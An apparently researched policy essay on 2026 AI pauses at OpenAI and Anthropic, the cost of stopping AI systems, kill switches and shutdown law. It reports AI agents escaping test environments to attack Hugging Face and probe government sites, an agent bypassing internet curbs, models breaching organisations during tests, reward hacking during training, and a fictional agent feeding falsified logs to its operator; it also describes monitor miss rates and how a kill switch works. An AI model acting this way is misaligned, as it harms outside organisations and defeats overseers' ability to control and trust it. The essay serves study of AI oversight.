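Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its technical report. OpenAI dates the early signs of trouble to late May. It opened an internal incident on 5 July, but the evaluations resumed before staff understood what the signs meant. The company accepts that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

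In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it immediately paused inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended.

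OpenAI held its largest planned run longer, starting it on 28 August, 39 days after identifying the attackers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. If it hadn't, the hold delayed the run but no progress was lost.

OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. It then required the strictest controls for work on Astra, and 11 days later many workloads had still not moved to environments that met them. Safety and alignment research moved first.

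No regulator ordered these measures. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official says that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

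OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no sum. The only number it published is for monitoring, which takes computing power equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored and continues after the pause ends. If a group of chips stands idle for two weeks, 14 days of output are lost, and a 20% overhead on the same chips uses up as much in 70 days. For work that OpenAI monitors all year, monitoring therefore probably takes more computing power than was lost in the pause.

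### The September pause

On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. If that rule covered this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

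OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates the decision to 25 September, within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites during the summer. OpenAI's report links the pause to the incident on 20 September.

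Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attack tests. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment, and they succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed these, improved its shutdown systems and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days in the title are counted from the incident. The wider pause, counted from 25 September, lasted six days.

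OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training now runs without internet access. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had checked the fixes.

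OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September incident, so it loses any of that work it can't reuse. The cluster that ran the training was not damaged.

### Anthropic's tests and training environments

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The breaches dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic paused the outside tests only after finding the breaches, roughly three to four months after the earliest one.

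*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models, while it built a monitor that blocks escape attempts by a model, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to agree to check that the test environment was sealed before each evaluation, to state in writing what the model may access and to monitor every run. By 31 August the tests and most of the training were running again, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer monitor.

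Anthropic gave no estimate of what these pauses cost. The LessWrong commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that the training pause was plausibly much more expensive than the testing pause. That seems likely, because pausing training delays the model itself rather than its test results.

Anthropic had also done safety work earlier in the year, and its main expense was staff time. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system behind them, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Separately, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. If the engineers spent two months on this work, it took about 25 person-years.

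In February, Anthropic discarded three days of technically successful training on Mythos Preview. The model was in reinforcement learning and had begun to find ways of earning rewards without doing its tasks properly, so the company went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared. The newest readable checkpoint is normally the right one to use after a power cut, but after a safety problem it may contain the problem, so the last usable checkpoint can be days older. Repeating three days of work on 10,000 chips would cost $1.44 million at the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, though Anthropic hasn't said how many chips the run used.

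### A model that did not start training

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In his essay, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment first, and that no incident caused the delay. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. It has also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, though Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

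Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei says they will make up for some of the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

Outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, makes this objection but argues that the company did delay something, because its share prospectus of 26 October had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress against competitors and cost it revenue. The post adds that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, so the delay did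 not keep new products off sale that month.

Amodei has described a larger sacrifice, writing in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to Amodei's November essay, thezvi agrees that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices but adds that at other times it doesn't.

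### Powered machines and reusable capacity

A power cut leaves every chip in a data centre idle. In these halts, the companies could give chips other work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest one waited, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that it shifted resources towards safety. If r is the share of the idle capacity that the owner can use for something else, the earlier cost formula becomes

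cost = N × c × (T × (1 − r) + L)

For 100,000 chips at $2 an hour, a two-week halt with no lost progress costs $67 million if nothing else can run. If other work fills 80% of the capacity, the cost falls to about $13 million. Neither company has published the share of capacity that other work filled. An order banning all AI work would push that share towards zero, even if the machines stayed on.

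The halts show that technical restart time can be a negligible part of a stop, but they provide no evidence about storage repairs, cold starts or failed hardware. Meta's full restart on about 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, or 0.05% of two weeks. OpenAI needed the rest of its halt to rebuild isolation, extend monitoring and test the result. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that slowing down in this way means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period.

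### Customers and a day's revenue

Neither company described stopping a paid service as part of these halts. OpenAI's statements about the August pause cover training and research, and the work it resumed on 1 October was reinforcement learning and "internal inference". Anthropic's new testing rules don't apply to customers who use its ordinary models. OpenAI did warn that Astra's monitor might interrupt individual legitimate tasks, pausing them in ChatGPT for the user to review or stopping them altogether when another company's software was using the model.

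Stopping a whole service would put far more money at risk than stopping research. In *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), Axios relied on unnamed sources for its figure. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Reuters relied on one unnamed source for the rate at the end of July. Dividing by 365 gives

- OpenAI: $70 billion ÷ 365 = about $192 million a day, or $8 million an hour
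- Anthropic: $65 billion ÷ 365 = about $178 million a day, or $7.4 million an hour

At $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle GPUs cost $4.8 million a day. OpenAI's reported daily revenue is 40 times that.

The loss from a one-day stop would differ from a day's revenue, however. Monthly subscribers would usually keep paying, and some companies that pay for each use would run the same work the next day. The provider would also save some electricity. But customers who moved to a competitor might not return, and large contracts may promise credits. The share of OpenAI's revenue that comes from use customers would neither postpone nor have paid for in advance isn't public. If it were 40%, a day's stop would cost about $77 million before credits and lost customers. A long halt would be worse because subscribers would start cancelling.

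### Automatic shutdown

OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. People still decide whether to stop many of the cases the monitoring flags.

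On 9 November OpenAI introduced a tool that carries out such decisions. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can, within 35 seconds, stop any research job from getting further output from a model. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), each job registers and receives an identification number, and jobs that involve agents need an approved safety case. Whenever a job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks that the number is still valid. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by cancelling its number, which makes the software refuse further requests. Cancelling can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software stores recent answers from Control Room instead of asking every time.

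Those 35 seconds start only when a person or program has decided to stop the job. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity, and staff may then take another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took their full time, the cut-off would make up about 1% of the hour from detection to stop.

Control Room blocks model output but leaves the hardware on. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the rest of a stopped job may keep running, and that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of the jobs it has stopped. Pretraining doesn't involve requesting output from a model, so a pretraining run would presumably have to be stopped another way. OpenAI's paid services have separate systems for taking a model down.

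If Control Room fails, all research inference stops. That prevents a fault from leaving agents uncontrolled, but it means an ordinary software failure could halt OpenAI's research. Any cold start would also take an extra step, because engineers would have to restore Control Room before research models could produce anything.

Axios reports that Anthropic has focused more on whether automatic monitors notice dangerous behaviour. In its tests, monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time.

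## Whether recovery costs delay an order to stop

The managers who ordered the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic kept their data centres running, so they could expect the machines to be ready when the pauses ended. An order to switch off whole buildings, or to withdraw a model that millions of people use, would be harder to undo, and the evidence behind it might turn out to be wrong. Some writers on AI safety expect such an order to come too late. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

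- Recovering from a stop is slow and costly.
- Whoever decides on the stop bears that cost.
- Nobody can be sure, when the decision is due, that the danger is real.
- The order therefore comes later than it should.

### Why people might hesitate

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, wrote *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* for Second Thoughts soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The board had the power to remove Altman, but pressure from the people around it soon forced it to take him back. Newman expects anyone who tries to shut down an AI system to face the same pressure. Shareholders, staff and customers will object because the cost falls on them, while the benefit, a lower chance of an unknown disaster, is spread over everyone. If the stop works, nothing happens, and critics ask whether it was necessary. Each short delay seems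 reasonable, but the delays add up until little time is left.

His historical examples are NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite warnings about the cold, the late order to evacuate New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, and NASA's decision to leave the Artemis I Moon rocket on its launch pad during a hurricane in 2022. The Artemis example is the closest to a recovery cost, because moving the rocket indoors would have delayed the launch considerably. But NASA had accepted a delay about six weeks earlier, when it moved the same rocket indoors before another hurricane. After staying outside during the later storm, the rocket launched successfully within days.

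Newman picked cases in which people waited too long. Postponed launches and timely evacuations leave fewer records, so his examples can't show how often people hesitate. A commenter on the essay also disputes the OpenAI case, arguing that people turned against the board only once it was clear the board had no good reason to give. Newman himself describes the board's explanation as a failure.

### What a stop costs and who pays

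Past outages support the premise that recovery is slow, but only for some kinds of stop. Recovery from a sudden loss of power has taken from under two hours to several days, while a training job on healthy machines can restart in minutes. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps, with disconnection from the electricity grid last because it is the "least precise and costliest". The last column of the table is an inference from past outages and does not come from the paper.

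| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail | What has to recover afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough | Nothing |
| Voluntary network disconnection, cancelled credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts nobody knows about | Connections and accounts |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | The model's service and any backlog |
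| Shutting down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Everything from power to jobs, after an orderly shutdown if time allows |
| Forced network disconnection | Network companies and the site's operator | One missed connection is enough | Connections, backlogs and repeated requests |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad | Everything from power to jobs, possibly from an unknown state |

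Some delays in stopping a data centre would occur even if recovery were free. Cutting the grid connection may not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly. They expect that if companies refuse to act, the realistic route will be a court order, which takes time.

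The grid becomes relevant only after the other steps have failed, and Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why those steps might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree in time that the situation is serious enough. Recovery costs directly affect the developer's willingness to act, and perhaps how quickly people agree. In the paper's fictional example, though, nobody delays because of the cost. The problem surfaces late because an AI agent feeds falsified logs to the firm that runs it, and the developer of the underlying model has no control over the machines.

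A company that stops its own AI pays for idle chips and loses income, although its customers bear much of the total loss. A government that orders a stop bears little of this cost, and one order from June 2026 suggests that governments can move fast when the cost falls on someone else. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 three days after the model's public release. The order also covered Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected security firms. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

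Anthropic restored access in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It first had to train a filter to block the demonstrated method of bypassing the model's safeguards. The government has not published its directive, so outsiders can't tell whether officials weighed Anthropic's losses.

A shutdown harms governments indirectly, for example by setting them back against a rival country. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed calls for slower AI development, suggesting that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This is evidence of a government weighing economic cost, but he was describing the cost of staying stopped or slowed down, not the cost of restarting.

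### Evidence of delay

The premise about uncertainty is the easiest to support. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control over an AI system. They warn that vague definitions encourage people to "cry wolf" over lesser events and make real early warnings harder to recognise. Officials may also learn of a problem late. California's current law requires developers to report incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as a high bar.

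Direct evidence that recovery costs cause delay would be a record of someone who thought a stop was justified but postponed it because of the cost of restarting. The published accounts of the 2026 AI incidents describe delays, but attribute them to signs that staff missed or misunderstood. Companies have little reason to publish any financial discussion that took place. The nearest case from a data centre is the Daejeon fire, where staff may have delayed because they feared damaging the network, because they did not know the procedure, or both.

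Perez's study covers many more cases. Two language models from different companies classified some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under rules fixed in advance, and Perez kept 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority to order it or the technical means to carry it out was missing. Legal or institutional gaps were more common when the harm was to information, the economy or society, and technical gaps when the harm was physical or the system was an AI agent.

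These results suggest that recovery costs don't delay an order to stop, but they can't rule it out. If a company had the authority and the means to stop but kept running to protect its income, news reports would seldom reveal the reason. The 80% figure probably also overstates hesitation, since a system that somebody stopped before it did harm may never appear in a collection of incidents.

People also fail to act when restarting is quick and easy. Perez describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit worker stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. An escalator takes moments to restart, so some of the delay in larger emergencies may come from confusion or people expecting someone else to act.

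Researchers who plan for AI emergencies generally infer leaders' reluctance to order a shutdown from how they expect leaders to behave. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed one plan for a world in which leaders take no serious steps until AI has already caused substantial harm. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the resulting damage will be manageable. The argument about recovery costs depends on this prediction, which is plausible but concerns officials who have never faced the decision.

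Gruetzemacher summarises three 2025 reports on such emergencies from the research organisation RAND. Somani and colleagues emphasise preparation within organisations and coordination between them, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that governments urgently need response plans. Vermeer examines last resorts such as shutting down the internet or setting off an electromagnetic pulse at high altitude, and finds that a complete worldwide network shutdown would be particularly difficult. As Gruetzemacher describes them, the reports discuss how to respond and don't measure whether the cost of recovery has delayed a response.

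### Colonial Pipeline in 2021

An expensive restart does not always delay a stop. Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a control-room employee found a ransom note on a company computer, and a supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop. Staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of it by 6:10 a.m., the chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a Senate committee the following month. The company began restarting the pipeline on the afternoon of 12 May and took several more days to return to normal. Many petrol stations in the south-eastern states ran dry in the meantime.

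The decision to shut down the pipeline was easier than one about AI might be. The ransom note was clear evidence of an attack, and the supervisor could give the order from the control room. Colonial owned the pipeline, so it would have paid for much of the damage if the attackers had reached the equipment that controls it. Staff may also have expected a shorter interruption. Some press reports suggested that Colonial also stopped because the attack had hit its billing system and it could not be sure of charging customers correctly for fuel. In that case, continuing would have been less profitable, so stopping would have cost the company less.

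Concern about recovery did influence Colonial's decision to pay a ransom. Blount said he approved the $4.4 million payment because the company did not know how far the attackers had got or how long the restart would take. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, alleging that it had not planned adequately for shutting down and restarting by hand, and that this had made the disruption worse.

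### How sure a decider has to be

A simple formula shows when recovery costs should matter. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, C the cost of the stop including recovery, H the harm if nobody acts, and S the share of that harm that a stop would prevent. On average a stop prevents p × S × H of harm and costs C, so it is worth ordering when

p > C / (S × H)

If C is $0.5 billion, S is 0.5 and H is $50 billion, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 25, or 2%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody can estimate S or H well for an event that has never happened. At the earlier illustrative figure of $77 million a day, OpenAI would lose about $0.5 billion by stopping its paid services for six and a half days. That amount is more than seven times the earlier estimate for leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, so for a company that sells AI, the lost business would probably matter more than the restart.

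A company that pays the full cost of a stop but would suffer only a tenth of the harm counts H as $5 billion, and its threshold rises to 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 20%. When the chance of danger is between 2% and 20%, the company would keep running although a stop would be worth its cost. It need not be biased or dishonest to do so. More generally, if the decider bears a share a of the cost and a share b of the harm, its threshold is

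a × C / (b × S × H)

A government that bears none of the recovery cost would order a stop on any suspicion of harm. Neither the government nor the operator is well placed to decide, because the operator bears too little of the harm and the government too little of the cost.

Low thresholds produce many false alarms. Among stops ordered at a suspicion of exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 will turn out to have been unnecessary. The 50 stops cost $25 billion and prevent $25 billion of harm on average, so the formula counts them as just worthwhile, but an official would have to defend 49 apparent mistakes. Each one may also make people slower to respond to the next alarm. If F is the extra cost of a false alarm, the threshold becomes

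(C + F) / (S × H + F)

With F at $0.5 billion, it rises from 2% to 3.9%.

The rarer the danger, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a real emergency begins on one day in 10,000, and a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those days and on 1% of ordinary days. After an alarm, the chance of a real emergency is only 0.9%, which is too low to justify a stop. If a second monitor with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 45%, which is high enough even for the company that waits for a 20% chance. This calculation assumes the monitors are independent, and the second alarm adds nothing if both read the same falsified logs.

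Checking takes time, and the longer a stop is delayed, the less harm it can prevent. Suppose a check would settle whether the danger is real. Waiting for the result avoids a needless stop, which saves (1 − p) × C on average. If S falls by an amount D during the check, the average loss is p × D × H. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if

D < (1 − p) × C / (p × H)

The table uses the same illustrative costs. Its last column assumes that each hour of waiting reduces the share of the harm that a stop prevents by 5 percentage points.

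| Chance that the danger is real | Largest fall in S worth accepting | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 points | 9 h 48 min |
| 10% | 9 points | 1 h 48 min |
| 20% | 4 points | 48 min |
| 50% | 1 point | 12 min |

On these figures, a decision-maker should spend a full hour checking only if the chance of danger is below about 17%. A company might have good reason to spend an hour checking a weak warning, but doing so after a strong one would be a serious delay.

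### How laws treat the cost

Legislators have paid more attention to whether a stop is possible than to what happens after it. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may run again. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but it rarely specifies who decides or when.

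California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits and a kill switch, and would have made them more clearly liable for harm. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a full shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that it singled out models by size and expense, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky, so the veto is not evidence that recovery costs block such laws.

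Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit, suspend or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident" outside testing. Covered incidents would include unintended actions by the system that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million of damage. They would also include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding an ability from a monitoring system, even if no damage resulted. The bill covers systems that needed more than $100 million of computing power to develop and are sold by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

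The bill deals with the cost of a stop mainly by trying to limit it. An order must be proportionate to the incident. In writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and less drastic measures, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version. The company must preserve the model's weights, which would make a restart possible, and warn users where practicable. It can appeal within 48 hours, but must obey the order in the meantime. The bill provides no compensation and sets no conditions for restarting. It gives a company 15 days to report an incident, so the Secretary might learn of a danger too late for an order to be useful.

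A company that ignored an emergency order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Stopping could cost OpenAI $77 million a day, nearly four times as much, so the fine alone might not outweigh the cost of complying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, and defying the order would damage a company's reputation.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and its official U.S. Congress record lists no later step. The related Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", so an order could come before any incident. In mid-September, WLRN expected no substantive action soon on any of the AI bills because the House was about to leave until after the midterm elections.

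Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the companies, which would pay for a stop, decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked this fast route but did not defeat the bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

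Two days later Newsom issued an executive order that revived part of what he had vetoed. It told state agencies to recommend changes to California's law by 16 November, including a kill switch for the most advanced models. An independent organisation would continually check that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names the experts he appointed on 23 September to help. Press accounts of the order do not mention recovery or compensation. At the start of December Newsom, whose term ends in January, was planning another order so that agencies could prepare to enforce new AI rules before the legislature passes them, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new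 AI* (2026). The kill switch is therefore still a proposal.

### Making a stop easier to order

Several proposed remedies would shorten the decision to stop. Newman would give an independent body with clear criteria the power to shut down an AI, much as a range safety officer can destroy a rocket that leaves its course. Perez recommends a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every site where it could be halted, and emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on. Standing authority of this kind does not reduce recovery costs, but it cuts the time spent finding someone willing and entitled to act. Colonial's supervisor had such authority, and OpenAI wants its shutdowns for severe issues to become fully automatic.

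Gruetzemacher recommends automatic stops for AI systems that have got out of hand by accident, and compares them to the rules that suspend stock trading after a steep fall in prices. These "circuit-breakers" stop activity quickly and are designed to be easy to reset. Against an AI that actively resists control, he prefers a series of deliberate, increasingly severe measures that officials keep in place until they are confident the threat has gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for large-scale shutdowns of power and other infrastructure, because a false alarm could be disastrous.

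Rehearsed restarts would lower C, and halving C would halve the threshold, from 2% to 1% in the example. Cloudflare restarted its Oregon data centre far faster the second time it lost power, though not all of the improvement came from practice. But if restarting becomes too easy, people may do it too soon. Newman recalls that Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay in 2016 and accidentally switched it back on a week later. Gruetzemacher warns that if officials lift their restrictions before removing the threat, they will face the same threat again, so rehearsals should also include deciding when it is safe to resume.

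Partial halts change the decision more. Suppose a partial halt costs a tenth as much as a full one ($50 million) and prevents half as much harm (S = 0.25). It is worth ordering once the chance of danger reaches $0.05 billion ÷ $12.5 billion, or 0.4%. Going on to a full stop would cost another $450 million and prevent another quarter of the harm, which is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 3.6%. With a partial halt available, a decider should act earlier but wait longer before stopping everything.

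A partial shutdown is possible only if somebody has built the controls for it. Anthropic had to cut off all its users after receiving an order that covered only foreign ones. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues judged that controls on an entire data centre were technically ready, but that controls built into chips or software, which could restrict particular kinds of work, had no working prototypes. OpenAI has since built a tool that can stop individual research jobs from using its models, but a government would need controls that it could trust without relying on the company.

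Compensation would shift some or all of the cost of a stop from the company to the government. If the government repaid nine-tenths of a company's loss, the company that would suffer a tenth of the harm would again have a threshold of 2%, because it would bear a tenth of both the cost and the harm. Repaying the whole loss would reduce its threshold to zero and might encourage careless stops or careless development. The government would also have more reason to hesitate, because it would be paying for the stops it ordered. That could be better than a government with nothing to lose, but an official short of money might also delay a justified order.

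### When waiting is right

Hesitating to order a stop is sometimes good judgement. Perez notes that people can stop a system without cause as well as fail to stop it, and that even an escalator can injure its riders if it stops suddenly. In the June dispute, Anthropic argued that the method of bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair, transparent legal process based on technical facts. If Anthropic was right about the facts, the order withdrew two models from all their users because of a danger that the public faced even without them.

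The case for caution is stronger for larger shutdowns. Gruetzemacher expects that an emergency shutdown of power and production could affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. He would therefore require extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level before anyone ordered one, though he accepts that this evidence may not come quickly. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt AI development, also say that a halt should preserve AI's benefits and be reversible once safety is assured.

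The right threshold for stopping can change when everyone's losses are counted. The $0.5 billion in the example is what the stop costs the company. If it also cost hospitals, shops and other customers $4.5 billion, C for society as a whole would be $5 billion and the right threshold would be 5 ÷ 25, or 20%. The company that suffers only a tenth of the harm would also stop at 20%, but only because it ignores both its customers' losses and the rest of the harm. An observer who saw it keep running at a 10% chance of danger could not tell from that alone whether self-interest had delayed the order or the order was not yet justified. To find out, an investigator would need the company's own estimates of the danger and of its customers' losses, written down before it made the decision.
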